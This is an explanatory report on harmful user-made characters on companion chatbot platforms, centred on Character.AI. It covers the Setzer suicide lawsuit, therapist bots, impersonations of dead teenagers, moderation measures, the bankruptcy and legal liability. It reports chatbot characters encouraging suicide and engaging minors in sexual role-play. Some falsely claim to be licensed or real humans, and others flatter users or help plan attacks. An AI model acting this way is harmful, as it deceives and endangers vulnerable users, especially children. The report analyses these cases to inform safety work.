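Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Much of the public evidence comes from her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), which contains both documents and accusations.

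The conversations are the best-documented part of the case. Garcia's lawyers attached a full transcript of one exchange with the character and cited the police report on the last one. According to that report, Setzer told the character he was coming home, and it encouraged him. Screenshots show that the character repeatedly returned to suicide after he raised it, and that characters took part in sexual role-play with him. However, users can edit a character's replies, and some of the messages are labeled "edited", so Garcia could not tell what the model had originally written in those messages.

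Garcia alleged that Setzer became dependent on Character.AI within weeks of joining in April 2023, and that this led to lost sleep, depression and finally his suicide. A therapist who saw him five times late that year diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know he was using the platform. The company denied the allegations, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*. It later settled with the families who had sued it over harm to minors (Webb and Clayton, 2026), so no trial will decide whether the allegations are true.

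The complaint doesn't include the name of the character's creator or the number of people who had used it, so it is unclear whether Setzer talked to a popular version of Daenerys that the platform had promoted or one of many obscure ones. He also talked to several other characters, including a teacher and other members of the Targaryen family, and some of those conversations became sexual too.

Garcia's lawyers argue that the creator hardly matters, because the model writes everything after the greeting. To show this, they created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, and it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another, instructed never to tell stories, told one as soon as the tester asked. A handful of trials can't show how often this happens, but Kieserman and colleagues also found that creators do not fully control their characters. The creator of the Daenerys character may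 have put nothing sexual or dangerous in it.

The lawyers have better evidence that Character.AI promoted some other characters. In August 2024, a tester opened an account with a birth date that made the user exactly 13, and Character.AI recommended characters named "CEO" and "Step Sis". The conversation with CEO became sexual even though the tester wrote like a child talking to a parent. The tester wrote 80 words and the model generated 4,135. Character.AI's filter blocked replies eight times, but the sexual scenes continued.

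One side in a lawsuit ran this test, with one account and less than an hour of recording. It does show that the platform actively offered such a character to a user who claimed to be 13. Lee and Joseph's ten most-used characters include a Billionaire CEO, but it is unclear whether that is the same character.

Other families have made similar accusations. Tangermann reports in *AI Chatbots Are Leaving a Trail of Dead Teens* that the parents of Juliana Peralta, who was 13, sued Character.AI over her suicide. In their complaint, quoted by Futurism, they allege that a character called Hero encouraged her belief that she could move to another reality. They acknowledge that she may have first come across the idea elsewhere.

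An earlier death involved Eliza, a character on Chai. A Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to do so, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). It is unclear whether a user or Chai created Eliza, so the case may not involve a user-made character. It is also unknown whether Chai's system for ranking replies affected Eliza's replies to him.

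### Therapist characters with millions of interactions

According to the complaint, Setzer talked to at least two characters that offered mental health support. Garcia's lawyers took screenshots of one on August 30, 2024, when it had 27.4 million interactions. It claimed to be a licensed practitioner of cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression. That claim is plainly false, and it is more specific than the name "Psychologist", which also suggests a professional.

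The lawyers allege that such characters were among those Character.AI recommended most often. One of the featured characters on the account with the 13-year-old's birth date was "Mental Health Helper", which gives the allegation some support. When the tester asked whether it was a real doctor, the character replied that it was a real person and not a bot. In 2025 a therapist character also told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, "I am real. I promise."

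Character.AI displayed a line telling users that everything characters say is made up. Garcia's lawyers considered the line too small to notice, and in these conversations the characters directly contradicted it. The company knew that people used characters for therapy. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer said on a podcast in August 2023 that the company often heard from users who were using a video game character as their new therapist.

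For *No license required* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America tested five of the most-used therapist characters on Character.AI, whereas most investigators have looked for harmful characters. At first the characters discouraged dangerous decisions, such as suddenly stopping a prescribed medication, but these safeguards weakened in several places as the conversations went on. The testers also criticized the characters for flattery and poor protection of users' privacy.

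The weakening fits the pattern in *CompanionSafe*. The testers chose heavily used characters, so many people could encounter what they found. They did not test little-used therapist characters for comparison, so popular ones may be no worse than the rest.

It is also unclear whether false credentials make a therapist character more popular. Users may just want someone to talk to for free at any hour. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly therapist characters created around the same time gain interactions, with and without a claimed license. If both groups grow at the same rate, users want therapy, and the false claim does not make the characters more popular.

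### Characters imitating dead people

Jennifer Crecente was a high school senior in Texas when her former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, has a Google alert for her name. On October 2, 2024, it led him to a Character.AI character with her full name and yearbook photo.

A user made a Character.AI character based on a real woman, and it had received 69 inquiries, according to the Daily Dot (2024). Its profile described her as an expert on video games and journalism, which she was not. Her father suspected that an automatically generated biography had confused her with her uncle, who founded the video game site Kotaku. Her father emailed the company, and her uncle complained publicly. Character.AI said the same day that it was deleting the character for breaking its rule against impersonation.

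Later that month, The Telegraph found characters imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers murdered Brianna when she was 16. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024) reports that the Molly Russell character used her photo and a slightly misspelled name and claimed expert knowledge of her last years. Another character imitated Brianna's mother. The Brianna Ghey character offered itself as a guide for transgender teenagers, according to International Business Times UK's *Digital Clones Of Deceased Teenagers Molly Russell And Brianna Ghey*.

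Character.AI told the BBC that users had made these characters and that it had deleted them after learning of them (*'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*). None of these reports gives the characters' interaction counts or suggests that the platform promoted them.

In March 2025, Sewell Setzer's mother also discovered characters imitating her son on the platform she was suing over his death, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User*, Dupré counted at least four that were open to the public.

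The harm in these cases falls mainly on the families and does not depend on how many people use the character. Drew Crecente was distressed just by seeing the profile of the character imitating his daughter, though he never chatted with it. These cases are therefore strong evidence about moderation, but the Crecente case, at least, is not evidence about selection, because the character had fewer interactions than the median. It came to light only because Crecente was still following mentions of his daughter's name 18 years after her death.

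### Characters built around suicide, eating disorders and mass shootings

Shortly after Garcia filed her lawsuit, the technology news site Futurism began searching Character.AI for characters with dangerous themes. In *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, Dupré found many whose profiles advertised expertise in suicide prevention but that romanticized suicide in conversation. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Dupré (2026) recalls that one of them tried to talk her out of contacting a crisis line.

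Some users may have opened these characters because they wanted help. The profiles described the opposite of what the characters did, so even a large audience would not show that people wanted to talk to a character that encourages suicide.

Futurism also found characters that openly promoted anorexia, and others with romantic stories in which the user has an eating disorder. In one, a boyfriend holds the user after a relapse. This story is harder to judge because a user might find it consoling, and it resembles the greetings in Lee and Joseph's data in which a partner comforts someone during an autistic meltdown. But an expert Futurism interviewed about similar stories involving self-harm worried that acting them out makes self-harm more intense and appealing.

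In December 2024, Futurism reported finding dozens of Character.AI characters based on people who had committed mass shootings, most of them at schools. Many presented the killer as the user's boyfriend or a friend at school. Futurism also found scenarios set during real shootings and characters imitating the children who died. Some had hundreds of thousands of views, far more than the typical character. Character.AI deleted the examples the journalists sent but did not answer their questions.

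Futurism repeated the search in early 2026 and easily found more by keyword. One account had 24 characters based on mass killers, using the killers' real names and photos. Some characters had thousands of interactions. In the same period, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. Character.AI's characters helped with targets or weapons 83.3% of the time. That test measured how the model responds to such requests, which is a separate problem from users creating characters based on killers.

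Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, counted at least 16 Character.AI versions of the man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School and 20 of the man who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. So many versions show that the idea appealed to more than one or two creators. But establishing whether many users wanted to talk to these characters would require the interaction counts of all 36.

### Graphika's search of five platforms

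Graphika, a company that studies online networks, made the broadest count in *Character Flaws*. The company's analysts searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters active at the end of January 2025, using keywords related to the sexualization of minors, eating disorders and self-harm, and violent extremism.

| Type of character | Where | Number found |
|---|---|---|
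| Labeled as sexualized underage girls | Chub AI | 7,140 |
| Labeled as underage and available for sexual scenarios | Chub AI | About 4,000 |
| Sexualized minors | The other four platforms together | Over 100 |
| Hateful or violent extremist | Each of the five platforms | 50 at most |

Almost all of the characters depicting sexualized minors were on one platform, Chub AI. It mainly hosts character cards, which are files that people can download and use elsewhere with a model of their choice. Creators can therefore reach an audience without Chub AI running every conversation, and the platform's chat counts may miss much of the use.

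The numbers come from labels and search terms, so they are not estimates of how common these characters are. The analysts did not talk to the characters that sexualized minors, and their search could not find any that used other words. Gazetteer SF found 36 characters based on two school shooters, which is most of the 50 that Graphika gave as its upper limit for extremist characters of every kind on Character.AI. Either the keyword search missed many, or the number changes quickly as the company deletes characters and users publish new ones.

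Graphika also gives the number of chats for some of its examples. On Character.AI, three characters that promoted eating disorders had more than 3,000, 5,000 and 15,000 chats, and one depicting a trafficked child had 20,300. Several characters on Chub AI that sexualized minors had between 20,000 and 109,000. The most used example was a JanitorAI scenario involving forced sex, with 4.5 million chats, which Graphika included among its examples of sexualized minors.

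The analysts presumably chose striking examples for the report, so researchers could not use them to calculate an average. Still, at least one extreme character, the one in the JanitorAI scenario, found a very large audience. It's unclear how users found the scenario, but they may have come across it through searches, links from other sites, or JanitorAI's trending list.

### The communities that make them

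Eating disorder communities existed on X and Tumblr long before character platforms. Graphika found that members of these communities adopted chatbots early and exchanged advice on making them. They made "buddies", which claim to have the same disorder and praise the user for restricting food, and "coaches", which insult the user into eating less. Members discussed the coaches more widely. Like other hostile characters, the coaches give users something they want, in this case discipline. Graphika also got general-purpose chatbots to write like these coaches, so deleting characters can't entirely remove the problem.

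Fans of true crime made many of the characters based on killers. Graphika observed that most of the mass shooter characters seemed to be for erotic role-play, with the murders as backstory. These characters are an extreme version of the violent boyfriends that Kieserman and colleagues found unusually common among popular characters. By contrast, people who made characters only to spread hateful ideologies seemed to work alone.

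Communities devoted to explicit characters gather on Reddit, Discord and the anonymous forum 4chan. Graphika collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums over six months. Members broadly agreed that minors should stay off adult platforms but disagreed about which sexual scenarios were acceptable in fiction. Some thought that characters depicting minors went too far. The analysts found little concern about this on 4chan's technology board.

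These groups also give creators reasons unrelated to a platform's rankings to make characters. People on 4chan have held weekly character-making competitions since 2021, sometimes with themes that led to characters depicting sexualized minors. Some skilled creators take commissions, and others let users vote on what they should make next. These polls provide direct evidence, which the large catalog studies lacked, that creators respond to demand. But the demand comes from a small group of enthusiasts and may have little in common with what most users choose.

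### Celebrity characters and newer tests

In early 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on popular user-made characters on Botify AI that imitated well-known actresses in underage roles. The characters took part in sexually charged conversations with the magazine's tester. Botify AI removed the ones the magazine had asked about. The characters' popularity suggests that more than a few enthusiasts used them, but the actresses' fame may explain that popularity better than the characters' behavior does. A platform could test this by comparing their popularity with that of characters based on the same actresses as adults.

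In October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on "Bestie Epstein", a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It was easy to find on Character.AI and flirted with a reporter who had told it she was a child. The bureau also found characters imitating Anne Frank and Madeleine McCann, a British girl who disappeared in 2007. Character.AI removed the characters the journalists had flagged.

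A month earlier, the child-safety groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had published the results of a test in which adults posing as teenagers talked to characters on Character.AI. The adults reported sexual exploitation, emotional manipulation and offers of drugs, according to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI is dangerous for teens, experts say* (2025).

Such tests are sometimes recorded as real harm. The OECD entry *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025) treats coverage of this test as evidence of direct harm to minors. The testers were adults, so these conversations harmed no children, but they show what the platform's characters would write to someone who claimed to be a teenager. The entry also mentions a suicide linked to the platform, which is a separate case with its own evidence.

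Some tests show problems that would exist even without harmful characters. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that companions readily supported teenagers who wanted to leave school or move out without a plan. A model that agrees with users can give this support while playing almost any character.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms, many of them small. It found characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm, often behind an age check that only required ticking a box. Several of the platforms were trying to attract former Character.AI users.

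Minh Luong, the founder of the platform OpenCharacter, told the journalists that the incentives all favor keeping people on such apps for longer. Its roughly 100,000 users spent an average of 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. He had read many of their conversations and called some people's uses of the platform disturbing, though most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play. His account explains why a small company might tolerate a harmful character that holds users' attention, but it doesn't show whether harmful characters hold attention better than others.

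### Which cases bear on selection

The table below lists the cases with a published usage count, plus some prominent cases for which this report's sources give no count. Platforms count use differently, so only large differences between the figures mean much.

| Character | Reported use | Promotion by the platform | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 197 million | Alleged for therapist characters in general | Catalog study |
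| "Licensed" therapist | 27.4 million | Alleged for therapist characters in general | Garcia's lawsuit |
| Forced-sex scenario on JanitorAI | 4.5 million | Unknown | Keyword search |
| Mass shooters on Character.AI, 2024 | Up to hundreds of thousands | Unknown | Futurism |
| Characters on Chub AI that sexualized minors | 20,000 to 109,000 in several examples | Unknown | Keyword search |
| Characters promoting eating disorders | 3,000 to 15,000 in three examples | Unknown | Keyword search |
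| Jennifer Crecente | 69 | No sign of it | Her father's Google alert |
| Daenerys Targaryen | Unknown | Unknown | Setzer's death |
| Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey | Unknown | No sign of it | The Telegraph |

Only the first few characters had audiences large enough to make selection a plausible explanation. Even then, one character's popularity does not show that selection favors its type. Suppose users had published 1,000 characters with some harmful trait, and the trait had no effect on popularity. About 1.6% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's sample received most of the interactions, so around 16 of the 1,000 would still be in that group. A journalist could write an article using only those 16 harmful and popular characters as examples.

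Investigators' search methods add to the problem. Graphika and Futurism used keyword searches, which were bound to turn up harmful characters, whatever their share of the catalog. Garcia's lawyers started from a platform's recommendations, a method that shows what the platform promotes. The Consumer Federation of America tested the most-used characters. This approach is better for learning what many people encounter, but it lacks a random sample for comparison.

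Deletion, by contrast, can hide selection by making harmful characters look less popular than they were. A harmful character with a large audience is more likely to attract a complaint. When the platform removes it, its count disappears, and any replacement starts from zero. Futurism found mass shooter characters with hundreds of thousands of views in 2024 but mentioned only thousands of interactions in 2026. Interest may have fallen, or the company may have deleted the popular characters while users kept making new ones.

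For each character they remove, platforms could publish how long it had existed and how many interactions it had received, along with the same figures for a random sample of other characters. Researchers could then check whether the harmful characters had gained interactions faster than ordinary ones that had existed for the same time.

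## What platforms did about harmful characters

In November 2025, Character.AI took its most drastic safety measure by ending open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) for users under 18. It left most of its characters in place, and adults could still talk to them. Until then, the company had mainly removed characters after journalists, families or copyright owners complained, and had tightened the filters on what the model could write.

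No platform appears to have published figures on how such measures changed which characters are popular. But each measure acts on a character at a different point, which largely determines how it can affect selection.

| Measure | Who can still use the character | What happens to its interaction count |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter at creation | Nobody | It never starts |
| Removal | Nobody | It disappears |
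| Limit on search and recommendations | Anyone who knows it or has a link | It grows more slowly |
| Block for minors | Adults | Only adults add to it |
| Filter on replies | Everyone | It keeps growing, perhaps at a different rate |

### Word filters and blocklists

Character.AI has other checks on characters besides the keyword filter on its creation page. In October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued, the company said it also looked for harmful characters itself, using standard and custom blocklists (lists of terms that a platform does not allow), according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

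These checks run before users choose any characters, so they change which characters exist. But they work only on what creators write, and most creators write little. The name "Psychologist" contains no forbidden word. The suicide-themed characters that Futurism reported on advertised expertise in suicide prevention, which a word filter has no basis for blocking. A stricter list of forbidden words would also block harmless characters, such as a friend who supports the user's recovery from anorexia.

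Even obvious words can get through. Kieserman and colleagues came across a public character on Character.AI whose text described it as a "pedophile".

JanitorAI gives its moderators more discretion. Its *Content Guidelines Glossary* applies to tags, comments, pictures and usernames as well as characters, and moderators can remove anything they consider vague, misleading or contradictory. The rule against contradictions helps because a moderator who reads a text with conflicting ages can't know which age the chatbot will give. Moderators' decisions are final, which is a disadvantage for creators.

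### Reports and removal

Kieserman and colleagues reported the "pedophile" character to Character.AI, but it was still online several months later. The case was easy to judge, though a single report can't show how often moderation fails.

Dupré, who investigated the platform for two years, considers its moderation extraordinarily flawed and says the company mostly reacted to problems after the fact.

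Character.AI acted on a much larger scale in response to copyright complaints. By December 2024 it had deleted a group of characters belonging to Warner Bros. Discovery, including popular ones from *Harry Potter* and *Game of Thrones*, as Dupré recounts in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*. The company said it takes "swift action" against reported characters that violate copyright law or its policies. The deletions infuriated users. The removal was incomplete, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

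Disney made a similar demand in 2025, partly over safety. In a letter quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Disney wrote that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children, and that they were damaging its reputation. By October 1, Character.AI said it had removed Disney's characters.

A copyright owner can demand that a platform remove specific characters and sue if they stay. Nobody owns the idea of a jealous mafia boss, so no copyright owner can demand his removal. This kind of legal pressure removes characters because they are famous, whether or not they are harmful.

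The Warner Bros. deletions may also have affected the research on what users prefer. They came months before Kieserman and colleagues started collecting data in April 2025, and they probably explain why the curated list lacked popular Harry Potter characters. Part of the apparent advantage of original characters may therefore result from a copyright dispute.

Removing a character leaves its users looking for something similar. In the earlier example of a platform with two characters, removing A would give B all the views without any change to B. If B is a near copy of A, the removal achieves little. This may be why Futurism found characters based on mass killers again in 2026, after Character.AI had deleted the ones Futurism reported in 2024. To eliminate a type of character, a platform has to remove the copies at the same time, as Character.AI tried to do with the Warner Bros. characters.

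The random sample gives a rough upper limit on how often the company removed characters in mid-2025. Of the 3,392 characters that Kieserman and colleagues drew, 65 (1.9%) had become inactive before the researchers could collect their full text, a period of a few months at most. Creators may have taken down many of these themselves, so removals by the company were probably rarer.

### Limits on search and recommendations

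A platform can also leave a character online but show it to fewer people. If a character gains 1,000 new users a day, 700 of them from the front page and recommendations, hiding it there would leave it with 300 a day. But its existing users would continue chatting, and their messages could keep the character high in any list sorted by interactions.

Character.AI has not disclosed whether it ranks risky characters lower in its recommendations to adults. According to a Vodafone guide, users can hide particular character accounts from Feed and mute words they do not want the model to use. These controls help people avoid characters they find unpleasant, but they do not protect someone who is drawn to a character that is bad for them.

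### A separate catalog and model for minors

Character.AI went further for teenagers, limiting them to a narrower set of the platform's "hundreds of millions" of user-made characters, according to community guidelines reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. The company filtered out characters on sensitive or mature topics. If someone reported a character that the filters had missed, the company blocked it for teenagers. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, also quotes this policy on reported characters. A successful report could therefore leave a character online for adults, with its count intact.

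In early 2025, Dupré tried several popular characters on accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17. Characters from *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and ones based on Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, would not open on any of these accounts, though they all opened on an adult account. Dupré suspected that the company wanted to limit its legal liability, since both lawsuits then pending involved characters based on celebrities or well-known fiction.

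This block may have led teenagers who could no longer talk to a vampire from *Twilight* to try original characters instead, including the school bullies and billionaires. If many did, the block would have contributed to the success of original characters that Kieserman and colleagues observed a few months later.

The company also gave minors a different model. After reports of characters that broke its rules, it promised a model with stricter guidelines in a late 2024 update titled "The Next Chapter", according to Futurism. The new model was supposed to avoid romantic or suggestive exchanges. The same character could therefore flirt with an adult but not with a 15-year-old, even though its creator had written only one version.

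### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat to everyone under 18. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit in steps, Fortune (2025) reported. The ban took effect on November 25, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The Kentucky complaint, which cites a later company post, gives the date as November 24.

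The company needed a way to tell who was under 18. At first it estimated age partly from the type of character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This method may mistake adults who like school romances for teenagers, and a fifth of the most popular characters in the catalog have school settings. The Record reported that the company combined its own method with tools from Persona, an identity verification firm. If those failed, it would ask for an ID or a face scan, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

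Child-safety advocates welcomed the ban, but the age checks drew doubts from the start, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that children could still easily get into open-ended chats. No court has ruled on that allegation.

Minors could still make images and videos with characters, read their old chats and use Stories, in which the user picks characters and a scenario and follows a guided plot. Kentucky alleges that some Stories depicted explicit relationships and violence. Internet Matters, a British organization that advises parents, found characters based on Jeffrey Epstein and his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell still on the site. Users under 18 could not chat with these characters but could read their greetings.

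In October 2025, Meta was planning to let parents block their children's chats with AI characters, according to Fortune. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a child talks to its AI tools about suicide or self-harm. An alert may lead a parent to step in, but it does not change which characters Meta shows.

### How the ban could affect popularity

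The best evidence of any effect on use comes from Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive. Anand said the earlier protections for teenagers, including filtered characters and limits on romance, had already driven away much of the company's under-18 user base, and expected the ban to make more leave.

Less than 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users said they were under 18 in late 2025, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The true share was probably higher, because minors who had lost access to their favorite characters had a reason to lie about their age. For the same reason, some teenagers who seemed to leave may have only changed their stated age.

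Losing even a small group of users can change how characters rank if that group's preferences differ from everyone else's. Suppose character A has 100 million interactions and gains another 100 million a year, with minors accounting for 40% of its use. Character B has 80 million and gains 80 million a year, with minors accounting for only 5%. Once the minors leave, A gains 60 million a year and B gains 76 million. B is now more popular, but A stays ahead on the public counter for another 15 months because the total includes old interactions. During that time, a platform that ranks by the total would keep recommending A over B to adults because of minors' past use.

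Critics objected that the ban left the product's design unchanged. For adults, the catalog and its creators' incentives stayed the same.

### Filters on replies

Other measures act on the conversation itself. In October 2024, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when the platform detects words related to suicide or self-harm. It also said it had become better at detecting inappropriate content in conversations, especially those with minors. For users under 18, it ran stricter classifiers, which are programs that sort the model's replies into acceptable and unacceptable.

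Such filters were not very effective on the platforms that Wei and colleagues tested.

A reply filter doesn't change a character's ranking at first, but it can still affect selection if it interrupts some characters more than others. If it stops 1% of scenes with a shy classmate and 30% of scenes with a mafia boss, users of the mafia boss have more reason to leave. However, in some of the dangerous conversations in the earlier tests, a supportive friend or boyfriend gently agreed with a harmful plan. A filter that looks for violent or sexual words would miss these conversations while still penalizing the mafia boss.

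The order of ranking and safety checks also matters. A platform that ranks several possible replies by engagement, as Chai did, could discard the unsafe ones first without the user noticing. If it checks the most engaging reply only after picking it, it has to interrupt the scene whenever that reply is unsafe.

### Reviewing the most popular characters by hand

Because use is concentrated, a small team could check the characters behind most conversations. Roughly 48,000 characters received more than 80% of interactions in Lee and Joseph's sample. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 8,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for four to five people. Reviewing all three million would take about 504,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 280 people.

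The full catalog is larger than the sample. If the same 1.6% of 18 million characters received most of the use, the team would have to review 288,000 characters, which would take about 27 people a year. (The company's figure of hundreds of millions presumably includes private characters, which only their creators can open.)

In Lee and Joseph's sample, a review of the top 1.6% of characters by interactions would have included "Psychologist" but missed nearly three million characters, which together had up to a fifth of all interactions. It would almost certainly have missed the characters promoting eating disorders that Graphika found on Character.AI, which had 3,000 to 15,000 chats each. Half of the 784,137 characters on the company's curated list had more than 20,000 interactions, and that half is nearly 7% of the 5.76 million characters Kieserman and colleagues collected, so a character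 with 15,000 would rank well below the top 1.6%. The review would also have missed the character imitating Jennifer Crecente, which had 69 interactions.

In ten minutes, a reviewer could also miss harmful replies that come later in a conversation. That is enough time to spot a false claim to be a licensed therapist, but most of the unsafe seven-turn conversations in *CompanionSafe* began with a safe reply.

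When a platform reviews characters matters as much as how many it reviews. If it checks only characters that are already at the top, millions of people may have used a harmful one before anyone looks at it. The platform could instead keep each character out of recommendations until it reaches, say, 100,000 interactions and has been reviewed. Creators would dislike this, since a new character's first users would have to come from search, followers and links.

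### Using software to find less safe characters

Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the less safe characters from their public profiles. It reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged characters that really are less safe, with recall R, the share of less safe characters that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 score is 1 if the classifier makes no mistakes. If precision and recall are both 0.81, the classifier finds 81 of every 100 less safe characters and wrongly flags 19 others. A precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.96 would give the same F1, with more false alarms and fewer misses.

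The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when less safe characters are rare. Suppose it finds 81% of less safe characters and wrongly flags 19% of the rest. If half of all characters are less safe, its precision is 81%. If only 5% of three million characters are less safe, it correctly flags 121,500 of those 150,000 but wrongly flags 541,500 of the other 2,850,000. Its precision is then only 18%, which is far too low to justify deleting flagged characters automatically.

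It would be more useful for deciding which characters people should check. On the same assumptions, it would flag about 10,600 of the 48,000 most-used characters, including 1,944 of the 2,400 less safe ones, and miss the other 456. One person could review the flagged characters in a year.

Wei and colleagues suggest using the classifier to warn users before they open a character, to improve search and recommendations, and to help creators while they write. Warnings leave the choice to the user, and a warning on a villain could even attract users. Adjusting recommendations would affect selection most, because it would reduce a risky character's exposure before it becomes popular. When a creator is still writing a character, the classifier could not use popularity, one of its more useful features, because the character has no users yet.

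The classifier learned from answers to single questions, so it may also miss characters that become harmful only in longer conversations.

### Tags in the style of fan fiction sites

Tags can limit exposure to harmful characters without deleting them. Kieserman and colleagues point to Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site where writers and readers organize a huge number of stories with very specific tags. A reader can look for slow romances between rivals and avoid any story with a kidnapping. Character.AI allows creators only five tags per character, which is too few for that much detail. JanitorAI already lets users block tags.

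Tags make selection depend more on each user's preferences. A character tagged as possessive would lose exposure among people who block that tag and might gain it among people who search for it. That seems fair for adults who know what they like. But accurate tags do not solve the problem of harmful characters, because the tags also help people find those characters. Graphika counted more than 7,000 characters on Chub AI that were openly labeled as sexualized underage girls.

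Tagging also depends on creators being honest, and a creator who wants a large audience has a reason to leave off any tag that many users block. The classifier could help by suggesting missing tags. But neither the creators' tags nor the classifier's suggestions would capture much of what the model adds during a conversation, such as flirting during family role-play.

### Creative freedom, rival platforms and cost

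Many users object that safety measures spoil harmless fiction. In 2026, Character.AI added filters and age verification, and 404 Media found hundreds of posts complaining about the platform and several forums for people resisting the changes or seeking alternatives. The company also added advertisements, set usage limits and replaced popular models in the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much of the anger was about safety. One of the top posts was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess", which suggests that the platform's decline in quality may have helped at least one user.

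How much freedom users lose depends on the measure. Removing a character that coaches people to starve themselves takes nothing from fans of mafia romance, but a broad filter on replies affects every story, and users complained most about filtered kissing scenes. Platforms could answer much of this objection by acting on particular characters and dangerous real-world advice, and leaving adult fiction alone.

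Users who leave may go somewhere worse. Most of the alternatives that Wei and colleagues tested were less safe than Character.AI. But a stricter policy can still reduce the total harm if enough people stay. Suppose a platform gives unsafe answers 50% of the time and a new filter lowers this to 40%, while those who leave move to a platform with a rate of 65%. If a share s of users leaves, the average rate becomes

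40(1 − s) + 65s.

It stays below 50% as long as fewer than 40% of users leave. These numbers are invented, and the people who leave may be the ones most at risk, but the example shows that some migration doesn't by itself make a measure pointless.

Safety measures also require staff and drive away users. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. However, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. The legal costs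 also came largely from accusations that the company had done too little to protect users, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that safety measures ruin a platform.

Character.AI will probably continue under a new owner. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that the platform remove its characters, is to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain claims the company holds. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for December 7 and 8.

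Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the current safety standards. It will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but existing users will keep their characters and chat histories.

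## Who is legally responsible for a character that a user wrote

In the main American cases over user-made characters, families and state officials have sued the company that runs the platform rather than the users who wrote the characters. A federal judge allowed one family to argue that Character.AI was a defective product, but the companies settled before trial, so the court never decided whether it was.

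Responsibility is hard to assign because a harmful conversation has several sources. For a therapist character, a user may have written little more than the name, the model may have generated the false claim that the character is licensed, and the company's recommendations may have led other users to it.

Creators can be liable for what they write themselves, for example if they publish false claims about a real person. It is harder to hold them liable for the model's replies, because most creators write few instructions and the model doesn't always follow them. Creators are also often anonymous and unlikely to be able to pay large damages.

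### Immunity for content from users

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what others post. If a user publishes a defamatory profile, the victim can usually sue the user but not the platform.

The protection covers only information from someone else, and anyone who helped create or develop information is legally a provider of it. A platform therefore has a strong defense for a greeting that a user typed and a much weaker one for replies that its own model wrote. The platform could argue that the model was following the creator's and the user's instructions, but information can have more than one provider, so their part in a reply does not stop the company from being a provider too.

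Liability for ranking is less settled because courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Facebook kept its immunity when its algorithms recommended users' content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Both cases concerned material made entirely by users. A character platform could be immune for recommending a profile and still be liable for what the character says.

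### The free speech defense

Character.AI's other main defense is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through lawsuits. The company argued that its characters' replies are speech that users have a right to receive, like the dialogue in a video game. If courts agree, it will be hard to hold a platform liable just because a story is violent or a fictional boyfriend is controlling.

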